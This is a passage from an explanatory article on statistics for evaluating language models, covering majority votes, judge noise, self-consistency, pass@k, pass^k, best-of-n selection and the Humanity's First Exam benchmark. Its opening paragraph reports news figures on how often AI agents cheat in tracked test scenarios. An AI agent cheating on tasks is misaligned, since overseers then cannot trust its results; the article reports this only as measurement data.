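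Readers can confuse the two measures even when the tester has not. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker, states that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. With 25 scenarios, the smallest possible share above zero is 4%, so the figure can only be a share of runs. The report also states that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An interval that wide makes it risky to rank models a few points apart, but it still separates them from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%.

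### When to use a majority label

A majority label is the right measure when somebody will act on the majority. Suppose a website asks a model three times whether a post breaks its rules, and removes the post if at least two answers are yes. The vote determines what happens to the post, so the evaluation should score the majority label too, using the same number of answers and the same threshold. If the site later asks only once to save money, the old score no longer measures the accuracy of its decisions.

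A majority vote also makes sense when each item needs a single label, as when researchers use a model to sort thousands of texts into categories for later analysis. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) examined this use in social science, taking votes over several prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. For GPT-4o mini, the mean agreement rate rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. According to the study, this makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily more correct.

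Voting is easiest to justify when every vote labels the same thing. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text five times for 154 of Larsen's prompts, but for 9 of those prompts the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, put the identical texts into more than one category. That variation is pure measurement noise, and taking the majority of several verdicts on each text would reduce it. When the model gives different answers to a prompt, the majority verdicts on those answers could still be averaged.

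Even then, votes can share an influence that voting does not remove. Some testers save money by giving a judge a batch of items at once, and the judge's verdict on one item may depend on the others in the batch. *Judged in Company* (2026) measured how many verdicts changed when the same items were divided into batches differently. Majority votes over three orderings of each batch left 71% to 76% of those changes, and votes over nine orderings left 52% to 60%. Reordering a batch does not change which items are in it, so each item was judged alongside the same others in every vote.

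Labels are also useful to a developer who wants a list of prompts to fix, since a prompt that usually fails may need different treatment from one that fails occasionally. But the list, like any published data, should show the counts beside the labels. With three answers to each of the 100 prompts, the expected number of prompts with each count is as follows.

| Model | No yeses | One yes | Two yeses | Three yeses |
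|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.3 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| B | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Readers can use these counts to calculate the average, apply a different threshold, or see that model A is erratic and model B is not. They can do none of this from the labels alone, which give scores of 21.6% and 25%. Keeping the counts for each item, along with the number of unclear answers, adds almost nothing to the cost of generating the answers.

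## When voting corrects errors and when it does not

A majority label records what a model or judge usually outputs. If an item has a right answer and the usual output is wrong, voting makes the error more certain. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies to language models, gives conditions under which voting helps. If every voter has more than a 50% chance of being right and the voters err independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If every voter has less than a 50% chance, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

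When one judge votes repeatedly, the 50% condition applies to each item separately, so a judge with good average accuracy can still fail it on some items. The table shows three hypothetical judges, each with 70% accuracy on a single vote.

| Judge's accuracy on individual items | One vote | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 70% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 100% on 70% of items, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
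| 100% on half of the items, 40% on the other half | 70% | 67.6% | 50% |

When voting doesn't correct a single judge's errors, the 50% condition has usually failed, because votes from fresh conversations are independent once the item is fixed. Many papers instead describe the judge's errors as correlated. That is also true across the whole test, where the errors fall repeatedly on the same items, as they do for the second and third judges in the table.

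### How often judges change their verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two responses to each of 29 tasks. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at temperature 1.0, choosing response A, response B or a tie. The *flip rate*, the share of repeated verdicts on a task that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. About half of the tasks accounted for nearly all the flips. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight tasks, but had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. The highest flip rate for either judge was 56%, meaning that the most common of the three options received only 44% of the votes.

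Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts. A single verdict matched the 50-vote majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 votes.

These figures measure stability, because Yagubyan counts a verdict as "incorrect" when it differs from the 50-vote majority and had no human verdicts to check that majority against. A judge that always preferred the longer response would have a flip rate of zero. Some of the tasks may not have a right verdict, because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, and the judges gave both an average of more than 9 out of 10 when scoring them separately. The 11-vote figure comes from only two small judges from one provider, so it is not a general rule.

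At temperature 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one task still reached 50%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four more capable judges at temperature 0, running each ten times on the same stored answers. On Arena-Hard's 500 requests, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Caching may have hidden some flips.

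Ayyagari's percentages are not comparable with Yagubyan's, because Ayyagari counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If one of ten runs gives a different verdict from the other nine, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10%, but Ayyagari's is 20% because nine of the 45 possible pairs disagree.

Flips on individual items may hardly affect a ranking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. But for the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

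### Votes compared with human labels

To find out whether voting makes a judge more accurate, a tester needs labels from another source. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used human labels from SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. Three open models judged every summary three times. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%. The calculation in the last column assumes the judge is equally accurate on every summary.

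| Judge | One run (average) | Majority of three | Sampling off | Majority of three if errors were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% | 89.0% |

Voting improved all three judges by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Qwen3-32B gave the most consistent verdicts and gained least, because most of its errors were on summaries that it misjudged every time. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off hurts accuracy, but the safer conclusion is that it made the judges repeatable without making them more accurate.

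Weak judges may gain even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested the very small Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. The model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### Mistakes that more votes repeat

Voting does not correct errors caused by a consistent bias in the judge. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini's 50-vote majority favored response A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for whichever response comes first, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favored its own style, since it had also written every response A.

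A tester can offset position bias by showing the responses in each order for half of the votes. A judge that always picks the first response then produces a tie instead of a false winner. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, position changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from several larger MiniMax models. Swapping the order does not remove a judge's preference for its own writing, so the tester needs a judge from another model family to detect that preference.

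Judges may also be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that LLM judges are good at accepting correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones. Suppose that on each vote a judge has a 95% chance of accepting a correct answer and a 75% chance of accepting a wrong one. A majority of three votes then accepts 99.3% of correct answers and 84.4% of wrong ones, so voting makes the judge more lenient. Letting a minority of judges veto an answer helps, according to the study, but does not eliminate the bias. The study also uses a set of answers with known labels to estimate the bias and correct for it.

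Using different judges seems a natural remedy, since their leans might cancel out. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, and by the formula given earlier for correlated answers,

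9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a tester would need labeled items to know which judge was best. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A third of the items were those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of these "errors" are probably defensible readings.

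*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar problem among ten open models that judged which of two responses was better. Together, their votes provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across the panel. Changing the model family, prompt style or seed still did not eliminate the shared errors.

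A panel can still expose differences that rerunning one judge would miss. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran each judge ten times and found that scores for the same sample varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of 15 expected rankings of one model above another in all ten runs, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. On Arena-Hard, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above the open model Qwen3-235B. This may be self-preference, but some answers in that test were cut short, which could also have affected the rankings.

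### Answer noise and verdict noise

A judged score varies for two reasons. The model gives different answers to the same item, which is *answer noise*, and the judge gives different verdicts on the same answer, which is *verdict noise*. Suppose a tester takes n answers to an item and m verdicts on each. Let v be the average variance between repeated verdicts on one answer. Let a be the variance between answers that would remain if the judge assessed each one so often that its average verdict stopped moving. Then

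variance of the item's average verdict = a/n + v/(n × m).

More verdicts on each answer shrink only the second term. If the tester judges a single answer a thousand times, the variance is still at least a.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the judge classifies any answer correctly 90% of the time. Then a is 0.16 and v is 0.09. With one verdict on one answer, the standard deviation of the estimated harm rate is 50 percentage points. Nine verdicts on that answer reduce it only to 41 points, while one verdict on each of nine answers reduces it to 17.

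New answers usually cost more than new verdicts, so some re-judging may be worthwhile. For a fixed budget, the best number of verdicts per answer is

m* = √( (v/a) × (cost of an answer / cost of a verdict) ).

In this example, m* is 1.5 if an answer costs four times as much as a verdict, and 7.5 if the answer is a long agent run that costs 100 times as much.

Microsoft measured both kinds of noise in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The researchers collected three answers to each of 120 questions from each chatbot and graded every answer three times. A panel of three models did the grading by majority vote on each of 5,414 claims that the answers should contain. The table shows the standard deviation of the overall score due to each kind of noise, in percentage points.

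| Chatbot | Score | Between sets of answers | Between gradings of the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

These estimates are rough because there were only three sets of answers, but answer noise was larger than judging noise for every chatbot. Shaik and colleagues advise spending more on new answers than on re-judging. They calculate their confidence intervals from the three sets of answers, not the nine gradings, which avoids the pooling error described earlier.

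Re-judging can also reduce bias, which the variance formula leaves out. Random errors in yes-or-no verdicts don't cancel when the outcome being counted is rare. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the judge misclassifies any answer 5% of the time. The measured failure rate is 5.9%, because there are far more successes to misclassify than failures. Taking the majority of three verdicts on each answer lowers the measured rate to 1.7%, while collecting more answers with one verdict each only gives a more precise estimate of 5.9%. Voting helps here only if the errors are random. If the judge always gets the same 5% of answers wrong, the measured rate stays at 5.9%.

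A judge may also mark every answer a little too high or too low. This shift is not in either term of the formula, so collecting more answers or more verdicts from the same judge will not reduce it. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that, in the default setup, such differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. Stronger models had less answer noise in the same study, so the choice of judge may matter more than the number of answers as models improve.

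### Votes by the tested model

Majority voting can combine several answers from the model under test. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, *self-consistency*. It prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several complete solutions, and returns the most common final answer, ignoring differences in the reasoning. Self-consistency improved the results of all four models tested, without further training or human labels.

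When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer wins once there are enough votes. If it instead gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that wrong answer wins. Whether voting helps in the long run therefore depends on whether the right answer is the most common one.

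Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how to use just two independent answers per item to estimate the gain from voting. For an item that the model gets right with probability q, both answers are right with probability q², exactly one is right with probability 2q(1 − q), and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². The probability of exactly one right answer is more than twice that of two wrong answers if and only if q is above one half, which is also when voting helps on that item.

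Liu proves that the same comparison works for a whole test on which q varies. If pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none, a majority of three is sure to be more accurate than a single answer, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. Let c be the share of items with both answers right, d the share with one right and w the share with both wrong. Liu's limits on the gain from three votes then simplify to

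d(d − 2w) / (2(d + 2w)) at least, and d(2c − d) / (2(d + 2c)) at most.

The table applies these limits to two invented tests and to four of Liu's experiments. Gains are in percentage points.

| Test | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Accuracy of one answer | Possible gain from three votes | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, variable answers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | +3.0 to +9.0 | – |
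| Invented, steady answers | 70% | 10% | 20% | 75% | −3.0 to +4.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, duplicate questions | 46.7% | 37.6% | 15.7% | 65.5% | +1.7 to +8.0 | +3.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, question and sentence | 59.7% | 28.8% | 11.5% | 74.1% | +1.6 to +8.8 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question and sentence | 83.9% | 0.6% | 15.5% | 84.2% | −0.3 to +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K maths | 88.9% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 91.2% | −1.1 to +2.2 | +0.4 |

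In the duplicate-question task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in the question-and-sentence task, whether a sentence answers a question. The two invented tests have the same single-answer accuracy, but voting is sure to help only in the first. Voting can still help on a test that fails the "more than twice" rule, as the GSM8K row shows.

The limits in the table treat the measured shares as exact. After allowing for sampling error, Liu could guarantee gains of at least 0.70 points for Llama and 0.72 for Phi, with 95% confidence that both hold. The method also assumes fresh, independent answers. When Liu used copies of stored answers instead, every pair agreed and the method predicted zero gain, which was wrong by up to 0.78 points.

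A large gain from voting does not necessarily mean that a setup is good. Both guaranteed gains came from models running at temperature 2.0, which makes answers unusually variable, and Liu also randomly varied the wording of Phi's question. On the 1,024 items with a third answer, Phi's majority was right 81.2% of the time. A single answer to a fixed, direct version of the question was right 84.3% of the time, so voting recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the variation.

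Voting can also reverse the ranking of two models. On 8,192 question-and-sentence items, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 scored 0.86 points below Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2 when each gave one answer. Phi led by 0.37 points with three votes and by 1.04 points with five. Llama's answers hardly varied at the low temperature, so voting could not correct many of its errors.

Liu calculated the three-vote scores from five stored answers per item by averaging over all ten ways to choose three of them. If three of the five answers are right, seven of the ten choices include at least two right answers, so the item scores 70%. This method uses every answer, so the score does not depend on which three came first.

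### When the usual answer is wrong

On hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test of 198 questions with four options each. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but overall accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

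Both results can hold because the losses were more common but usually smaller. A question the model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60 if the wrong answers are split among the other three options. Voting was therefore slightly useful if only the total score matters, despite the paper's title. Llama's single-answer accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

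Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better still, but Bahuguna could not identify those questions from the answers alone. A rule based on agreement among the first few answers did no better than always voting. When at least three quarters of a model's answers agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found confident errors in larger models too. In a graduate course, 53 students each sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 answers in total. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its results, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

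The same mistakes recurred for different students, who had written their own prompts. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who asked. Some mistakes also recurred across companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 shared questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be a coincidence. Agreement between two providers' models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if their errors were independent.

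Mistaken beliefs about science explain only part of this. Shuffling the options changed many majority answers, so the models were partly choosing by position. A few questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct. Still, in every setup Ding tested, questions with higher agreement were more often answered correctly. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed also saved money, using 60% fewer answers with no increase in errors.

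High agreement is more reassuring on easier questions. Bahuguna describes research by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on financial questions that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly about 90% of the time. In 60% of the errors, the model gave largely consistent answers when the question was reworded. Since the models were wrong on only about 10% of questions, these consistent errors occurred on about 6% of all questions.

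### Measuring tool or system measured

Whether a vote is appropriate depends on whose outputs it combines. The three graders in Microsoft's office test are part of the measuring tool, so their votes reduce random errors in the marks without changing the chatbots' answers. Self-consistency votes on a model's own answers, so the system being measured now includes the software that collects those answers and picks a winner.

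If a product gives each user one answer, a tester who takes a majority vote over the model's answers to reduce noise will report the wrong quantity, as model A's majority scores showed. The tester can instead take a majority vote over the judge's repeated verdicts on each answer, and should then average the results over answers.

If a product takes five answers and returns the most common one, the test should include that vote. Each vote counts as one answer, so ten independent repeats require 50 model answers. The consensus score describes the model together with its voting procedure, so it should be published with the number of answers per vote and the rule for ties, especially if it will appear beside single-answer scores.

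A judge can also be the system under test, as in the earlier example of a website that removes posts by majority vote. The tester then needs labels from another source, preferably people, because another panel of language models may share the judge's errors and mark them as correct.

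## At least one success or success every time: pass@k, pass^k and best-of-n answers

Besides averages and majority labels, testers use two more extreme rules, one that asks for a single success among several answers and one that asks for nothing but successes. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k answers to an item succeeds, and *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. If the answers are independent and the item's rate is p, then

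pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A test's score is the average of these values over its items. With k = 1, both measures equal the average success rate. As k increases, the gap between them widens by an amount that depends on how success rates are spread across items.

| Model | One answer | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 65.7% | 2.7% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
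| B | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If a yes marks a correct answer, model A is 5 points ahead on a single answer, 41 points ahead on pass@3 and 22 points behind on pass^3. Model A is therefore the better choice for someone who can use one good answer out of three, and model B is better for someone who needs three good answers in a row.

The formulas apply to each item separately. A tester who puts model B's average of 25% into them gets a pass@3 of 57.8% and a pass^3 of 1.6%, when both are actually 25%. For a given average, pass@k is highest and pass^k lowest when every item has the same success rate, as with model A. Readers therefore can't work out either measure from a published average alone.

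### Estimating both from n answers

The true rates are unknown in a real test, so the tester takes n answers to each item and counts the successes, c. The standard estimates for one item are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k of the n answers. The first is the share of those choices that include at least one success, and the second is the share that consist only of successes.

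Suppose three of ten answers to an item succeed, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers from the ten. All three answers fail in 35 of these, so the other 85 include at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 85/120, or 0.708. All three answers succeed in only one, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.008.

The estimates that count choices are right on average, but putting the observed rate into the original formulas gives plug-in estimates that are, on average, too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. With an observed rate of 0.3, the plug-in values are 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 for pass@3 and 0.3³ = 0.027 for pass^3. These are exactly right if the item's true rate is 30%, but the tester doesn't know that, and the next ten answers may contain one success or five. One success in ten gives a plug-in pass@3 of 0.271 and five give 0.875. Their average is 0.573, well below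 0.657, because a shortage of successes lowers the result by more than an equal surplus raises it. Over many sets of ten answers from model A, the plug-in value averages 61.4% for pass@3, where the true value is 65.7%, and 4.7% for pass^3, where the true value is 2.7%. Testing more items doesn't remove this bias, because every item's estimate is biased in the same direction.

The tester could also take exactly k answers and check whether any of them succeeded. This estimate is also unbiased, but noisier. On 100 prompts, model A's pass@3 has a standard error of 4.7 points with three answers per prompt and 2.2 points with ten. Ten answers are also enough to estimate both measures for every k up to ten, but not pass@20, which requires at least 20 answers.

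With large n the numbers of choices become enormous: C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Software can avoid them by multiplying c small fractions instead, since

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = Π (1 − k/i), for i from n − c + 1 to n.

In the example, i takes the values 8, 9 and 10, and the product is 5/8 × 6/9 × 7/10 = 0.292. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.708, as before.

### Finding a solution and relying on one

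The pass@k estimator became widely known through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex and the HumanEval test. The paper credits the measure itself to Kulal and colleagues (2019). Chen and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of HumanEval's 164 problems and ran every program against that problem's unit tests, which are small checks that the program gives the right output. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer and 70.2% with 100 tries at each.

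Success rates varied a great deal between problems. If the rate had been 28.8% for every problem, 100 tries would have solved practically all of them. Among three of the problems, the easiest is 180 times as likely to be solved as the hardest with one try, but only about 2.5 times as likely with 100.

| What the program must do | One try | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 90% | ~100% | ~100% | 35% |
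| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | ~100% | ~0% |
| Decode text whose letters were rotated in groups of three | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | ~0% |

Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For a smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the tries more varied, which helps when only one has to work. But if a tester picks the best temperature for each k, the published scores describe the model under different settings. At the temperature used for pass@100, the model would have scored lower on pass@1 than the published figure.

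Counting one success out of many attempts makes sense for programming, because a programmer with good tests can throw away the failures, but a customer who wants a refund can't. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for tasks like the refund. They use pass@k to measure discovery and pass^k to measure reliability and consistency.

In τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer service for an online shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's rules. One simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of those is possible, she wants whichever saves the most money. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the facts she needed. The benchmark has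 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of just 1.9%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on a fair number of the tasks, and most of its failures were on the others.

The score also includes some variation that doesn't come from the agent. The simulated customer words things differently in each attempt, which Yao and colleagues want because real customers do too. But a mistake by the simulated customer can make the agent fail, and pass^k is sensitive to such failures. If something outside the agent's control spoiled 2% of attempts at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 85%. The automatic check can also err in the agent's favor. For example, it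 doesn't detect when the agent processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

GPT-4o's scores are now out of date, but researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train tool-using agents, reports it on τ-bench and on τ-trait, an extension with 218 tasks and simulated customers with different personalities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench because errors can build up over its long conversations.

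### Who picks the best answer

Papers and product announcements often report a "best of n" result, in which the model gives n answers to each item and only the best one counts. The meaning of the score depends on who or what picked that answer.

In some best-of-n tests, the answer is chosen by a perfect check that finds a right answer whenever there is one among the n, so the score equals pass@n. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice by an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance. Some users have such a check too. A mathematician can run a proof through a proof checker, and an engineer may already have tests that the new code must pass. Most people asking for medical advice or a summary have nothing like it, and neither does a programmer who wants a line of code completed. For them, pass@n counts a success whenever the model produces a right answer, even though they couldn't pick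 that answer out from the others.

A product can also use an imperfect selector, such as a reward model (a model trained to score how good an answer is) or the majority vote described in the previous section. Users get the benefit if the product runs the same selector with the same n. Chen and colleagues tested a simple selector on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. With one answer per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Picking from 100 answers this way raised that to 44.5%, while picking with the unit tests raised it to 77.5%, so the selector captured about a sixth of the gain from the unit tests. Using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random, probably because a sum favors short programs.

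Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024 with better selectors. They took several answers per item from Llama-3-8B and used two reward models, ArmoRM and FsfairX, to choose among them. With eight answers per item, the small model plus a reward model beat GPT-4-Turbo on the maths test GSM8K. With a perfect check in place of the reward model, it also beat GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU. The reward models still fell well short of the perfect check. Reward models have changed since then, so that gap can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

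The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because MMLU questions have only four options. A program that guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right on each try and an 87% chance of being right at least once in seven tries. By comparison, GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6% with one greedy answer. A high pass@k on a multiple-choice test can come from knowledge or from guessing different options, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The problem is much smaller on HumanEval, because random guessing is very unlikely to produce a working program.

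Even a good selector limits how much extra tries can help. Suppose a yes from model A is a correct answer, and a selector accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The product shows the user the first answer that the selector accepts, or the last one if it rejects them all. With three tries, the user gets a correct answer about 58% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a perfect check. With unlimited tries, a perfect check reaches 100%, but this selector reaches only 79%, because about a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong regardless of the number of tries.

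The remaining possibility is that a person picks after seeing the scores. A researcher might generate ten essays per topic, have a judge grade them, and publish the average of the top grades. No user could get that result without access to the same judge. The published average also overstates quality, because the highest grade for each topic is partly luck. If all ten essays are equally good and the judge's grades vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top grade will be about 7.7 points too high on average. Grading the chosen essays again and using only the new grades would remove that error, but users still wouldn't have a way to choose. The next section covers a different practice, publishing the best of several whole runs.

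### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind applied both measures to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark it released on November 24, 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

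The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variations. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic. DeepMind collected six answers to every prompt from each of 18 models, without web search or code.

The stricter score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each of the four prompts. By the estimator given earlier, a prompt has a pass^4 of 1 if all six of its answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. The family's pass^4 is the product of its four prompts' values, so a single wrong answer among the 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

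Family pass@4 is the more generous score. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean one right answer anywhere in the family or one for each prompt. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. The top five models all had a family pass@4 of 100% and got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 at 92.4%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7% among the models named here, while the weakest model scored 18.6%.

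Faisal's article opens by stating that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". That figure is the chance of at least one error in 16 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.2% chance of failing when asked one of these questions once.

Those two figures also show that the errors are concentrated in a few families. If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a family would be right only 70% of the time, but the actual figure is 92.4%. A 2.2% error rate comes to 0.35 errors per 16 answers, and because these errors all fall in 7.6% of families, each of those families has between four and five errors on average. One prompt that fails on all four attempts would produce that pattern, and so would several prompts that each fail occasionally.

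A family score combines two separate tests: repeating the same prompt and comparing different prompts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions and found that overall accuracy usually changed little, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases. A model could therefore give the same answer to a prompt every time and still have a poor family score. Kelly and colleagues also compute pass^4 for single prompts, which better measures how a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

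Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, concludes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions could fail most tasks with many steps. If every step is equally risky, at 97% accuracy per step the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 23 steps. But errors bunch in particular kinds of question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, though only 58% of the prompts included an image. An agent may therefore do far better or far worse than this calculation suggests, depending on how often its work involves those kinds of question.

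### Questions chosen because a model failed

In May and June 2026, DeepMind selected only seed prompts that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each prompt also had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. The seed prompts are therefore not a random sample of everyday questions.

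The test leaves out questions that all five panel models got right on every attempt, because its purpose is to find weak spots and a test on which every model scores 100% wouldn't distinguish between them. The omitted questions are presumably a large share of simple questions, so 92.4% is not an estimate of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra handles simple questions in general.

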